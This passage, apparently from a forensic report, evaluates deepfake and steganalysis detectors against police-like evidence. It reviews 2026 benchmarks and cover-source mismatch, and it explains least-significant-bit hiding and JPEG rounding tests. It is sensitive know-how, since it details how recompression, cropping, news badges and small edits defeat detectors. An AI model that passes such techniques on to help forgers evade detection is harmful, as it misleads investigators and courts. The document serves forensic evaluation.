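All four views depend partly on how often detectors are wrong on material like police evidence. Three large tests published between August and November 2026 used pictures and videos much closer to real-world fakes than most earlier tests, and nearly every detector did badly. The reasons for the poor results differ because detectors measure different things.

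### Detectors that look for a known trace

The oldest detectors look for a specific trace of editing, and one of the most useful comes from JPEG compression. When a camera saves a JPEG, it describes each 8-by-8 block of pixels as a set of numbers, divides each number by a step size from the quantisation table, and rounds the result. If the step is 5, the numbers recovered when the file is opened are all multiples of 5. Suppose someone then edits the picture and saves it again with a step of 3.

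| Value after the first save | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 3 | 0 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5 | 6.67 | 8.33 | 10 |
| Number stored in the second save | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

The new file has almost no 1s, 4s, 6s or 9s, though a picture saved only once would contain them. Software counts how often each stored number appears and looks for regular gaps like these.

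Gaps across the whole picture may come from a messaging app, but if they are missing only around one man's face, someone may have pasted the face in. Resizing the picture shifts the blocks, and saving it again at low quality can hide the pattern, so the software may find nothing after either step.

Sensor noise can also reveal that part of a photograph was inserted. The noise includes a fixed pattern that links the photograph to a phone and should run across the whole picture, so a patch without it may have come from elsewhere. But heavy compression weakens the pattern everywhere, and a phone's portrait mode can disturb it in a background that nobody edited.

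Someone who hides a knife in a photo by copying a piece of carpet over it creates two nearly identical areas. To detect the copy, software describes each small patch of the image as a list of numbers, finds patches with similar lists, and checks whether many of the pairs are the same distance and direction apart. A row of identical windows can cause a false alarm. This method doesn't work if the editor covered the knife with carpet generated by an AI tool, because the new carpet isn't a copy of another part of the photo.

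Many image generators work on a compressed version of a picture, then use a component called a decoder to turn the result into pixels, which leaves a trace. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, tested a method that compresses an image, decodes it again and measures how much it changed. An image that came out of the same decoder barely changes, while a photograph changes more. At a 5% false-positive rate, the method caught 94–100% of the images from four versions of the generator Stable Diffusion when it used the right decoder, but only 7–42% when it used a nearly identical version. An examiner with a disputed picture rarely knows which decoder to try. Ordinary handling also weakens the trace. Detectors that Pandey trained to recognise it lost 19 to 27 percentage points of recall after a mild blur, or after one resize and JPEG save.

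### Classifiers and general models

Developers train a classifier by showing a neural network thousands of pictures labelled "real" or "fake". The network scores each picture, and a training program adjusts the network's internal numbers so that its next scores will be closer to the labels. The network learns which clues to use through this process, without developers specifying them. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a classifier called PE-518 this way by training an existing image model on three public collections. PE-518 resizes every picture to 518 by 518 pixels before scoring it, which can hide small edits.

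A classifier can use any difference between the real and fake images in its training set, such as fine texture that generators get slightly wrong. Compression can remove that texture, and a phone's sharpening or noise reduction can imitate it. A new generator may leave a different texture that was not in the training set.

General models such as Gemini and GPT give written answers to questions about a picture, and they can use knowledge that no trace detector has. Yu and colleagues tested several of them on a fake picture of the Hollywood sign in a wildfire. Kimi-K3 classified it as fake because the sign had survived the fire and the letters and flames looked irregular. A GPT model classified it as real because the light and terrain looked right for a real fire.

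That knowledge helps less with a private event, because the news doesn't report things like whether a particular van was parked outside a particular shop last Tuesday. General models also use any text in the picture. In one example, GPT rejected a post about a train because the picture contained the watermark of OpenAI's video generator Sora, then accepted the same picture as plausible news footage after the researchers cropped out the watermark, as a forger could.

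### The pulse in a person's face

Researchers' attempts to use the human pulse show how quickly a trace can stop being useful. Each heartbeat sends blood into the vessels of the face, which changes the skin's colour too slightly for people to see but enough for a camera to record.

In May 2025 Zeno Geradts of the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI) presented a way to use this signal to recognise deepfakes. Forensic Magazine's *Scientist Develops Method to Use Heartbeat to Reveal Deepfakes*, which republished NFI's own account, describes the experiment. A researcher filmed volunteers who wore a smartwatch and a heart rate monitor, and measured colour at 79 points on each face. The colour changes corresponded to the measured heart rate when people sat still, moved a lot or were in poor light. According to NFI, deepfakes lack this changing blood flow.

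In the same month Fraunhofer HHI (2025), a German research institute, reported that deepfakes can show a heartbeat. In a face swap, a video of a real person supplies the movements and expressions, and the tiny colour changes from that person's pulse can carry over too. The pulse in the team's fakes matched heart measurements from the people in the original videos. Peter Eisert, one of the researchers, told BBC Science Focus (*deepfakes have heartbeats*) that a detector that worked well two years ago can completely fail today.

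The two teams used the same colour changes but may have measured different things. The German team combined the signal from the whole face into a single pulse. NFI's method analyses patterns of blood flow within the face, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch researchers use heartbeat detection to unmask deepfakes*. A face swap might copy the overall rhythm but get the local pattern wrong, so Fraunhofer HHI recommends looking at local blood flow. In the team's preliminary experiment, a classifier that used maps of local flow scored 87% on the area-under-the-curve (AUC) measure that NIST uses.

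The German finding therefore refutes the claim that deepfakes lack a pulse, but not NFI's method. NFI's experiment showed that facial colour follows the heart rate, but a face swap can inherit that signal, which limits what the experiment can prove. NFI's account gives no error rate for telling real faces from fake ones.

CLHC's *applicability of rppg based deepfake detection*, a later notice (September 2025) for a student project at NFI, states that it is not yet clear when deepfake detection based on rPPG, or reading a pulse from video, works in practice. The student would test the method with different cameras, lighting and compression, and find out how much of the original heartbeat survives in a face swap. Geradts had said that NFI could not use the method in casework before publishing the science. None of his 2025 publications listed by NFI (2026) is about blood flow.

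Geradts first had the idea more than a decade earlier but couldn't use it because video compression at the time removed the colour changes. A clip that has passed through several apps may still lose them, so a video without a detectable pulse could be either fake or genuine but badly compressed. Harraq and Aldwairi (2026), in *Physiological Signals as a Forensic Modality for Talking-Face Deepfake Detection*, found that the difficulty of detection also depends strongly on how the generator makes its pixels.

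### Fake images that people had used as evidence

Yu and colleagues searched news reports, fact-checks and social media posts for individual fakes that had circulated, often in support of a false claim. Most test collections instead get their fakes from image generators or from people who openly share AI pictures. Yu's collection contains 600 generated or edited images and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. People checked the evidence for every label, and nobody used a detector to choose the images.

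On average, ten visual detectors caught 28% of fakes and wrongly flagged 12% of genuine pictures. At those rates, a detector is 2.4 times as likely to flag a fake as to flag a genuine picture. If a detective thought a picture equally likely to be real or fake, a flag would raise the probability of a fake to 70%, and a clean result would lower it only to 45%. If a unit ran such a detector on 1,000 pictures from the public, ten of them fake, it would expect to flag about three fakes and 115 genuine pictures.

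Results vary widely around the average. The table uses balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of genuine images that the detector accepts, so guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy on eight other tests | Balanced accuracy here | Recall | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518 | 95.0% | 60.6% | 22.8% | 1.7% | 13 |
| B-Free | 86.9% | 66.6% | 36.3% | 3.1% | 12 |
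| CO-SPY | 71.1% | 53.5% | 33.5% | 26.5% | 1.3 |
| PGC | 76.2% | 50.5% | 15.5% | 14.6% | 1.1 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash (general model) | not tested | 79.2% | 60.0% | 1.6% | 38 |

PE-518's score fell from 95% to 61%, but its flags are still some evidence that an image is fake because it rarely flagged a genuine photograph. Its clean results are nearly worthless because it passed more than three-quarters of the fakes. A flag from PGC is worthless, and an examiner who knew only that both detectors had done well on earlier tests couldn't have predicted this difference between their flags.

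Gemini had the best result of the 24 systems in the test, and general models as a group did better than the visual detectors. The researchers gave the general models little or no time to reason, so they might do better with more. But some of their success may not carry over to police work. The fakes were already public, and Yu and colleagues warn that models may have been exposed to them before, which would not be true of a picture that a suspect had just made for a court case.

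The text around a picture also helped the general models. For 126 of the fakes, the researchers had both the full post and a crop showing only the picture. Cropping lowered these models' recall by an average of 13 percentage points. Recall fell by 45 points on the 12 posts where the crop removed both a sign of AI generation and text about the claim, but hardly changed on the 35 where it removed neither. Cropping raised the visual detectors' recall by an average of five points, probably because it removed irrelevant material.

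Combining detectors also has limits, because most of them can mistake the same fake for a genuine image. On 96 of the 600 fakes, at least three-quarters of the systems in each of three groups (visual detectors, general models and language models specialised in forensics) judged the image real.

### The photograph of the cleared fire hazard

One picture in the collection closely resembles the evidence that police handle. Somebody submitted a photograph of a shopfront as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared, but two parked vehicles had been edited out of it. None of the 24 systems both accepted the original photograph and rejected the edited version.

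Yu and colleagues had 20 such pairs, each an edited picture and its original. Most systems accepted both pictures as genuine in 17 of the pairs. Gemini classified both correctly in eight pairs, more than any other system, while PE-518 did so in none.

Changing the threshold would help some detectors more than others. B-Free gave the edited version a higher fake score in 13 of the 20 pairs but classified both pictures correctly in only four. With a better threshold, it might have classified a few more pairs correctly. PE-518 scored the edited version higher in only nine pairs, about as often as expected by chance, so no threshold could make it reliable.

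Small edits are hard to detect because most of the picture is still a real photograph, and averaging over the whole image can hide evidence of a change in one corner. Small edits are also an obvious choice for someone who wants to mislead an investigator, since removing a car or changing a number plate takes less effort than inventing a street. In another case, someone had used AI to sharpen low-resolution footage, which added clear facial details that the recording did not contain. Twenty-three of the 24 systems classified the result as real. Police who received that picture might search for a face that the AI had partly invented.

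### Video after several reposts

Video detectors have more information to use than image detectors, because they can compare frames as well as analyse each one, but the files they analyse are also more compressed. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested 18 video detectors on 10,000 clips, about 70% of them fake. Some of the fakes were generated from the first frame of a real video, and others were real videos in which AI had replaced a person, changed the lighting or added footage. More than half of the source videos showed subjects such as crime, disasters, surveillance and war. Every clip then went through one to 20 simulated uploads, with compression settings measured on real uploads to WhatsApp, TikTok, X and three other platforms.

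Liu and colleagues compared the detectors at thresholds where each flagged only 1% of genuine clips. A detector that scored clips at random would then catch 1% of the fakes. The best detector, WaveRep, caught 14.1%. Skyra-RL, which is based on a language model, caught 11.4%, and no other detector caught more than 4%.

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers ran four of the detectors on the same clips before and after compression. WaveRep had an AUC of 98% on an older test and 93% on the new clips before compression. Within five re-encodings, its AUC was close to 50%, which is chance. WaveRep relies on faint, fine-grained patterns that generators leave in areas such as sky or smoke. Video compression saves space by discarding detail that viewers won't miss, and these patterns are among the first details lost. After 20 re-encodings, a generated frame and a genuine one had almost the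 same noise.

Skyra-RL's AUC, by contrast, fell more because of the new generators and subjects than because of compression. It dropped from 74% on the older test to 63% on the new clips before any compression, and compression then lowered it by only about six more points.

Detectors can also flag genuine footage as fake. The researchers included real videos with common camera faults, such as a lens hunting for focus or grain from poor light. D3, a detector that measures how the picture changes between frames, had a false-positive rate 39 percentage points higher on these videos than on ordinary ones. A bystander filming an assault at night could easily produce such a video.

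Two detectors that judge a video's content, Skyra-RL and Ivy-xDetector, missed more fakes in the scenes where police most need help. Recall fell by about 13 percentage points for each when clips showed CCTV footage, war, crime, accidents or disasters. Liu and colleagues think these fakes are harder to detect because real footage of such events also has poor quality and chaotic movement.

### A second video test with commercial generators

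In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with different material. Their collection, RA-Bench, has 1,830 real clips of events such as wars, disasters and accidents, and 16,056 fakes. Nine generators made the fakes, starting each one from the first frame of a real clip. Someone could plausibly deceive people the same way, by using a genuine photograph of an event to generate footage of what supposedly happened next.

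Seven traditional detectors had AUCs between 68% and 99% on earlier tests, but on RA-Bench their average AUC was between 44% and 57%, depending on the generator. In 26 of the 63 combinations of detector and generator, the AUC was below 50%, meaning the detector usually rated fakes as more genuine than real clips. No detector was best against every generator.

These detectors failed before any simulated sharing, whereas WaveRep did well on Liu and colleagues' clips until the clips were compressed. The two tests differ in several ways, including the detectors used, but the generators probably matter a good deal. Five of RA-Bench's nine generators are commercial products, while Liu and colleagues used mostly openly available models. D3 was included in both tests. Its AUC was 69% on Liu and colleagues' clips, but on RA-Bench it averaged 54% against open generators and 35% against commercial ones.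 WaveRep's good result on uncompressed clips may therefore not hold for fakes from commercial services.

Liang and colleagues also simulated sharing, on a smaller set based on 150 real clips. They re-encoded each video, halved its width and height, reduced it to eight frames per second and added a fake news badge. Across five set-ups, Skyra and another language-model detector, BusterX++, caught an average of 46% of the fakes before these changes and 1.4% after all four. Their average balanced accuracy implies that they still flagged about 7% of genuine clips. Because this was a higher rate than for fakes, a flag had become weak evidence that a video was real.

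Much of this loss came from the news badge rather than picture quality. Adding the badge to re-encoded clips cut recall from 30% to 14%, although the scene was the same, and a forger could add one in seconds.

### Shortcuts that inflate test scores

Part of the gap between results on old and new tests comes from accidental flaws in how researchers collected the files for the old ones. If the real and fake files differ in some irrelevant way, a detector can score well by using that difference.

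GenImage, a widely used collection of real and generated images, stores the real ones as JPEGs and the fakes as PNGs, which lose no detail. A classifier trained on it can learn to treat JPEG compression marks as a sign that a picture is real. It would then do well on other GenImage files but badly on police casework, where a forger might have saved a fake as a JPEG, or an examiner might have saved a genuine picture as a PNG to avoid further damage.

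Image size can also reveal which test images are generated. Chameleon's creators intended the collection as a difficult test with realistic images from the web. Pandey found that every real image in it is exactly 500 pixels wide, but only one of its 11,170 generated images is. A program could get an almost perfect score by checking only the width.

Fixing such a problem can create another. Pandey used two methods to make the real photographs in a third collection the same size as the fakes. His detector beat a rival by 4.4 percentage points when he shrank the photographs, but lost by 9.7 points when he cropped them. A buyer who saw only one of these comparisons could choose the wrong product.

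Video detectors also rely on shortcuts. Skyra receives a written timestamp with each frame. When Liang and colleagues replaced the timestamps with frame numbers and left the images unchanged, Skyra's balanced accuracy on 633 especially convincing fakes and their matching real clips fell from 72% or more to 54%. Most of its apparent skill on those clips had come from the format of the timestamps.

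The two video tests guard against some of these shortcuts. Liang and colleagues used the same compression format for real and generated clips. Liu and colleagues gave real and fake clips the same range of lengths, removed the files' metadata and kept the correct answers on a private server so developers can't tune a detector to them. Yu and colleagues left their images unaltered, which is more realistic but leaves differences between the sources. Nearly half of their fakes came from five fact-checking sites, and 59% of their photographs came from two broadcasters.

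### What better methods could fix

Some newer methods avoid some of these faults. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, built a detector without training it on any labelled fakes, so it couldn't learn shortcuts from a badly assembled collection. It uses a model that represents both pictures and text as lists of numbers. The researchers took descriptions such as "an AI-generated painting of an animal" and "a painting of an animal made by a human artist", and found the direction in which their lists differ. A picture's score depends on how far it lies in that direction.

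The researchers then corrected for the effects of image size and file format. They saved the same genuine photographs in 133 combinations of the two, measured how much each combination shifted the detector's score, and subtracted the expected shift. The detector had an average AUC of 98.2% on 24 test collections, including nine from the web and social media. It still reached 94.6% when the researchers paired formats in the least favourable way.

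This is good evidence that detectors don't have to depend on file format, but weaker evidence about how well they work on real cases. PE-518 also scored 95% on earlier collections, some of them from social media, before it failed on fakes that people had passed off as evidence. The new detector would need to pass the same test, including the edited shopfront.

Calibrating a detector on a police force's own footage offers a more immediate improvement. The force may have few fakes from the newest generator, but it has plenty of genuine material. It could run the detector on 2,000 genuine clips from closed cases and set the threshold at the score that only 20 exceed. The false-positive rate on similar footage would then be about 1%, regardless of the rate the vendor advertises. Pandey also set thresholds this way, using only real images.

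Calibration would control false alarms but not misses. At a 1% false-positive rate, even the best of Liu and colleagues' detectors missed 86% of the fakes. PE-518's AUC fell from 99% on earlier tests to 57% on Yu and colleagues' images, so a badly placed threshold was not its main problem. A police force that calibrated such a detector would get a few useful flags but should give no weight to its failure to flag an image.

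Developers can also train detectors on degraded material. Liu and colleagues recommend training on clips that have already passed through social media compression, then testing on a separate collection. Their results suggest that this training has a limit, because a detector can't learn from a pattern that compression has erased. Pandey found that training with processed images did not help on pictures from the web. Combining several kinds of evidence in one detector may help more. D3, which does this, kept its modest AUC of about 69% through 30 re-encodings, while WaveRep lost almost all of its detection performance.

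The strongest reply is that police can often get the original file. WaveRep fell from 93% on clips as they left the generator to about 50% on the versions that people forwarded. If an examiner receives a WhatsApp copy of a video, asking the sender for the phone may improve accuracy more than buying a better detector. An original can also make a detector unnecessary. Anyone who compared the two shopfront photographs would have noticed the missing vehicles.

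However, detectors can fail even on clean files. The traditional detectors in RA-Bench performed near chance on videos that nobody had reposted. A forger can also deliberately hand over a degraded copy and claim that the original is lost.

### How closely the tests resemble police evidence

None of the three tests used police case files. The files they used most resemble material that police collect from the internet, such as an anonymous video of an attack or the posts that international courts use in war crimes cases. For that material, the low recall suggests that detectors may miss many fakes, so a result that finds no manipulation should carry almost no weight.

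These results are less informative about a video taken directly from a seized phone or a shop's recorder. Such a file may have gone through only the device's own compression, so its traces could be stronger than those in a clip with 20 simulated uploads. But CCTV recorders often compress video heavily, and a small or grainy picture may have lost its traces before police arrive.

The false-positive rates are particularly hard to apply to police material. Yu and colleagues' genuine pictures came from news organisations, whose photographers use good cameras and whose editors choose sharp pictures. Police receive blurred phone photographs, screenshots and pictures of screens. The higher false-positive rates on videos with camera faults suggest that a detector could wrongly flag this material more often, but measuring the difference would require a test on such pictures.

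The fakes differ as well, because Yu and colleagues could include an image only if someone had exposed it and documented how it was made. Fakes that nobody has exposed are missing, and some may be harder to detect. Child abuse images are also missing, although sorting them is one of the main reasons police want detectors. Results on adult faces, street scenes and disasters are a poor guide to how often a detector would wrongly set aside a photograph of a real child as fake.

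Police laboratories could narrow this gap without publishing any evidence. They could edit copies of files from closed cases, test detectors on them, and report only the error rates. The edits could include small ones, such as removing a car from outside a shop.

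## Whether searches for hidden data can avoid false alarms

Hidden data changes a picture far less than an edit does, so an unfamiliar phone or an extra round of compression can cause even more errors in steganalysis, the search for hidden data, than in the detection of edited images. False alarms also add up when many files are searched. On the seized drive, a 5% false-positive rate produced about 500. Researchers have reduced the rate to about 1 in 10,000, but only for one kind of file and under conditions that a real drive may not meet.

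### Hiding a letter in eight pixels

A greyscale picture stores the brightness of each pixel as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), which a computer writes as eight binary digits, or bits. Changing the last bit changes the brightness by only 1, for example from 142 to 143, which is too small a difference to see. The simplest hiding programs replace these last bits with the bits of a message. In the standard computer code for text, the letter H is 01001000, so it fits into eight pixels.

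| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original brightness | 142 | 142 | 143 | 144 | 147 | 147 | 148 | 149 |
| Original last bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bit of the letter H | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New brightness | 142 | 143 | 142 | 144 | 147 | 146 | 148 | 148 |

Four pixels change by one step each, and the other four already have the right last bit. The recipient recovers the letter by reading the last bits in sequence.

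This kind of hiding changes how many pixels have each brightness. Replacing the last bit can turn 142 into 143 or 143 into 142, but it never turns 143 into 144. An encrypted message has about as many 1s as 0s. If a clean photograph has 1,200 pixels with a brightness of 142 and 800 with a brightness of 143, a message that fills the whole picture leaves about 1,000 pixels at each value. The counts for 144 and 145, 146 and 147, and so on even out in the same way. In 1999 Andreas Westfeld and Andreas Pfitzmann published a test that measures how even these pairs are. If nearly all of them are more even than in ordinary photographs, the picture probably carries hidden data.

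The test works best on long messages. If a message used only a tenth of the pixels, the counts in the example would be about 1,180 and 820, which could easily occur in a photograph with no hidden message. A negative result therefore doesn't show that a picture contains no hidden data.

Newer hiding programs make different changes, so tests designed for the old ones no longer work on them. Butora and Bas, in *Size-Independent Reliable CNN for RJCA Steganalysis*, describe how researchers turned to machine learning instead. They take many pictures with no hidden data (cover images), hide data in a copy of each, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. At first researchers chose the measurements themselves, such as how often neighbouring pixels differ by a certain amount. Neural networks now learn which measurements to use and make fewer mistakes.

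### Why a new camera can look like a hidden message

A classifier trained this way learns what clean pictures look like only from its training set. Suppose neighbouring pixels in those pictures differ by 2.0 brightness steps on average, and hiding a message raises the average to 2.1. A threshold of 2.05 would separate the two groups well. But if a new phone's sensor is slightly noisier, its clean pictures might average 2.3, and the classifier would flag nearly all of them. If another phone smooths its pictures heavily, its clean pictures might average 1.7, and the classifier would miss messages hidden in them.

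Software that detects hidden data makes more errors on pictures unlike those it was trained on, a problem called cover-source mismatch. Other image software has a similar problem, but software that recognises a dog relies on large, obvious features. The changes a hiding program makes are usually smaller than the differences between two cameras. *Cover-source mismatch in steganalysis* (Mallet, Beneš and Cogranne, 2024) is a systematic review of 102 papers on the problem. In one study it covers, using different cameras raised a detector's error rate from 15% to the level of random guessing.

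Mallet and colleagues measure how much the error rate rises when a detector is trained on pictures from a different source than the ones it judges. In their illustration, a detector trained on source X misjudges 20% of source X's pictures, while one trained on source Y misjudges 33% of them, so the mismatch adds 13 percentage points. When a detector trained on X judges Y's pictures, the increase is only three points, because Y's pictures are hard to judge even with the right training. A vendor who shows that its product copes with a switch from one camera to another has therefore not shown that it copes with the reverse.

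How a picture was processed often matters more than which camera took it. Across the studies in the review, late processing steps tended to do more damage than early ones, and JPEG compression did the most. Resizing matters because the software blends neighbouring pixels to calculate new ones, which changes the noise. Cropping does much less damage because it only discards pixels. The program that converts a camera's raw data into a picture can also make a difference. In one comparison, two of the numbers that describe a JPEG block tended to rise together when one program converted the photographs, but moved in opposite directions when another did.

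Someone who exports holiday photographs with an unusual program could therefore have hundreds of flagged pictures and no hidden data at all.

### Strong false alarms from ordinary noise

Detectors also make mistakes on pictures from a camera they were trained on. In *Effect of Acquisition Noise Outliers on Steganalysis*, Kaziakhmedov, Fridrich and Bas (2025) investigated whether a few pixels with unusual sensor noise could cause these errors. They took 503 outdoor photographs with one Nikon camera, added simulated noise to match a more sensitive setting, and cut the results into small tiles, keeping 57,480 of them. They then trained a neural network to detect one method of hiding data and picked out the 3% of clean test tiles that it flagged most strongly.

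In these tiles the researchers found pixels where the random noise happened to resemble a hidden change. On average, adjusting about 1% of a tile's pixels by a single brightness step was enough to turn a strong false alarm into a correct result. When they chose the pixels at random, they had to adjust about a quarter of the tile's pixels. Changing about 190 of a tile's 65,536 pixels, or under 0.3%, could also make the network flag a clean tile that it had confidently passed.

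Requiring a high score does little to protect an innocent person, because random noise in a few hundred pixels can produce one. If the suspect had taken the photo a second later, the noise would have been different and the detector might not have flagged it.

An older detector based on 12,753 statistics chosen by researchers was much less sensitive to these pixels, because its statistics describe the whole tile. But it was less accurate overall. Its average error (the mean of the miss rate and the false-positive rate) was 32%, compared with 20% for the neural network. The tiles were uncompressed, and Kaziakhmedov and colleagues expect the effect to be weaker in most JPEGs, since compression removes much of the noise.

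### Fitting the training pictures to the case

One remedy for mismatch is to train a single detector on pictures from many sources. Another is to train several detectors and use the one whose training pictures are closest to the file in question. The single detector did better overall in the studies that Mallet and colleagues compared, although a few well-chosen sources can work better than a huge, unplanned collection. Choosing among several detectors can work very well, but only if one of them was trained on pictures similar enough to the file.

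In *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation*, Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2026) instead create training pictures to suit the case. Their software starts with 500 pictures from the collection under examination, and no one needs to know which of them carry hidden data. It measures how the noise in neighbouring pixels varies together, then learns a small filter that gives other photographs the same pattern. It also compresses those photographs with the suspect's JPEG settings, which anyone can read from the files. The researchers then hide data in copies of these photographs and train a detector on the pictures with and without hidden data.

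The test used pictures by three Flickr users, each with a different camera. The table shows how many percentage points the mismatch added to the detector's error rate.

| Training pictures | Sony | Nikon | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same JPEG settings only | 37 | 30 | 45 |
| Mixture of eight sources | 14 | 7 | 36 |
| Closest of eight sources for each picture | 27 | 0 | 35 |
| Adapted to the collection | 7–9 | 6–9 | 24–27 |

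Adaptation was the most consistent method, but its errors are still far too high for searching a drive. The detector's error on the Canon pictures was 1% with training pictures from the right source, but at least 25% with adapted pictures, when guessing would give 50%. Even the Sony result has an average error of about 8–10%, and a search for something rare needs a false-positive rate well below 1%.

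The test was also easier than most casework. Each collection came from one photographer who used one camera and one JPEG setting and did not resize the pictures. The researchers knew which hiding method to look for, and the messages were large. A seized computer usually holds pictures from many cameras, websites and apps, and an examiner may not know which hiding program to look for.

A detector can fail solely because it doesn't know the hiding method. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stego Battlefield*, tested eight detectors against 12 methods that hide pictures or text. They scored the detectors with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of data-carrying pictures found with the share of flags that are right. A detector called StegNet scored 0.98 against the method it was trained on, but 0.01, 0.06 and 0.01 against three others. Since the test had equal numbers of clean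 and data-carrying pictures, a score of 0.01 means the detector found at most 1% of the data-carrying ones.

Detectors could do just as badly when the photographs changed but the hiding method stayed the same. In one such test, the scores of four detectors fell from 0.97 or higher to 0.03 or lower. The low scores reflect missed hidden data, so they mainly limit what can be concluded when a detector finds nothing. But a suspect could still face a false alarm from a high-scoring detector. One with 98% recall and a 2% false-positive rate would score 0.98 and still wrongly flag about 200 of 10,000 clean pictures.

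Finding training pictures that resemble the suspect's is much harder than getting enough computing power. Most of the detectors that Sun and colleagues tested needed about 1.5 thousandths of a second per picture, so each could scan 10,000 pictures in roughly 15 seconds.

### Rounding errors in the highest-quality JPEGs

Butora and Bas avoid much of this problem by studying the rounding that occurs when a program saves a JPEG. The camera and earlier edits have little effect on this rounding because it happens so late. The method works only on files saved at quality 100, the highest setting. About 14% of pictures uploaded to Flickr are saved at that setting.

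When a program saves such a file, it rounds the 64 numbers that describe each 8-by-8 block to whole numbers, so opening the file doesn't reproduce the original pixel values exactly. A pixel that was originally 142 might come back as 142.2, which the software rounds to 142 for display. The detector uses the remainder, here 0.2.

In a clean picture, most remainders are close to zero. Rounding the 64 numbers typically shifts each pixel by about 0.29 (the standard deviation), so about 92% of pixels stay within half a step of their original value. Hiding data changes some of the 64 numbers by a whole step, which moves the pixels further from their original values and spreads the remainders more evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. Butora, Bas and Cogranne (2023), in *Analysis and Mitigation of the False Alarms of the Reverse JPEG Compatibility*, calculate that the variance of the remainders is about 0.064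 in a clean picture, compared with 0.083 if they were spread perfectly evenly.

A neural network turns each picture's remainders into a score. Butora and Bas found that the scores of clean pictures follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, so a threshold can be calculated instead of found by trial and error. In a normal distribution, only 1 value in 10,000 lies more than 3.72 standard deviations from the average on a given side, so a threshold at that distance should give a false-positive rate of the same size.

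The standard deviation depends on the size of the picture. A large picture has more remainders to average, so its score varies less. Butora and Bas proved that, for all but the smallest pictures,

variance = *a* ÷ *n* + *b*

where *n* is the number of overlapping regions that the network measures. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the network and on the program that saved the JPEGs. In their experiment *a* was about 36.5 and *b* about 0.0002, which gives these thresholds:

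| Picture size in pixels | Regions (*n*) | Standard deviation | Distance from average to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 | 441 | 0.29 | 1.07 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 2,809 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| 2,048 × 2,048 | 13,689 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

If an examiner used the threshold for the largest pictures on the smallest ones, the software would flag about a quarter of those with no hidden data. Most such networks add blank borders to pictures, but the researchers also had to prevent this because the borders shifted the average score by an amount that depended on the picture's size.

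Butora and Bas checked the formula on 40,000 clean pictures, cropped to six sizes that they had not used to fit it. The measured false-positive rate closely matched the calculated one, even near 1 in 10,000. The match there is approximate, because only about four false alarms would be expected at each size. But for a version of the network trained on pictures of several sizes, the measured rate began to differ from the calculated one below 1 in 100.

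The detector also found very small messages. When the message had one bit for every hundred numbers in the file, the average error fell from 17% for pictures 1,000 pixels square to 2% for those 2,000 pixels square. The detector did slightly better on two hiding methods absent from its training set. This contrasts sharply with the detectors that Sun and colleagues tested. The likely reason is that clean pictures here have such predictable statistics that almost any hidden data disturbs them.

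### One false alarm in a million

*Towards Dependable Steganalysis* (2015), by Tomáš Pevný and Andrew Ker, sets a stricter goal of a false-alarm rate that is known precisely and is no higher than one in a million. For an innocent person with 10,000 photographs, lowering the rate from one in 10,000 to one in a million would cut the chance of at least one false alarm from 63% to 1%.

In theory, Butora and Bas could reach a false alarm rate of one in a million by raising their threshold from 3.72 to 4.75 standard deviations. But their test had too few pictures to check whether the scores still follow the bell curve that far from the average. By their own rule of thumb, measuring a rate of one in a million takes about ten million clean pictures, and they had fewer than the 100,000 needed to measure a rate of one in 10,000.

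### When a different program saved the picture

The calculated threshold also assumes that the same program saved all the pictures, but programs round differently. The most common JPEG software rounds each number to the nearest whole number. Another program, mozjpeg, rounds and then adjusts some of the numbers to make the file smaller, and a detector can mistake these changes for a short hidden message. Some cameras drop the fraction, so even in clean pictures the remainders are spread almost evenly.

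Butora and colleagues trained a neural network to detect hidden data, using pictures saved by one program, and set its threshold for a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. It wrongly flagged 8% of clean pictures saved by mozjpeg, 16% of those from Flickr and nearly all of those saved by dropping fractions. At the Flickr rate, an examiner searching a drive with 10,000 clean pictures would get nearly 1,600 false alarms instead of the expected one.

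Training on 146,000 Flickr pictures instead solved most of the problem. With its threshold set for 1 false alarm in 10,000 on a separate set of 145,000 Flickr pictures, the new detector found 87% of the data-carrying ones. It flagged no clean pictures from mozjpeg or the common JPEG software. But it classified every picture saved by dropping fractions as clean, even those with hidden data, because the remainders look the same with or without it. The researchers also had to assume that none of the pictures they downloaded from Flickr already carried data.

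The researchers then changed the detector so that it declines to judge a picture when its score is close to zero. It declined all the pictures saved by dropping fractions and about 6% of those from Flickr, and recall on Flickr rose to 93%. This is an improvement for police, because an examiner who gets no result knows to try another method, whereas a false "clean" would end the search.

All the Flickr pictures in this test were the same size, and the test of the size formula used only one JPEG program. A real drive holds pictures of different sizes made by different programs, and even a small share of unfamiliar files can cause many false alarms. On the seized drive with ten data-carrying images among 10,000, about 90% of flags were right when the false-positive rate was 1 in 10,000. If 5% of the clean pictures came from a program that raised their false-positive rate to 16%, the detector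 would produce about 80 false alarms instead of one, and only 11% of its flags would be right.

An examiner can reduce the risk of false alarms by checking each file's quality setting and looking for signs of which program saved it, then leaving out any file of a kind the detector was not tested on.

### Judging a whole collection

An examiner can ask whether a person's whole collection looks as if it contains hidden data, instead of judging each file separately. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of clean pictures. If a suspect has 1,000 pictures and all are clean, the examiner should expect about 50 flags, and rarely fewer than 36 or more than 64. Chance alone would not plausibly produce 100.

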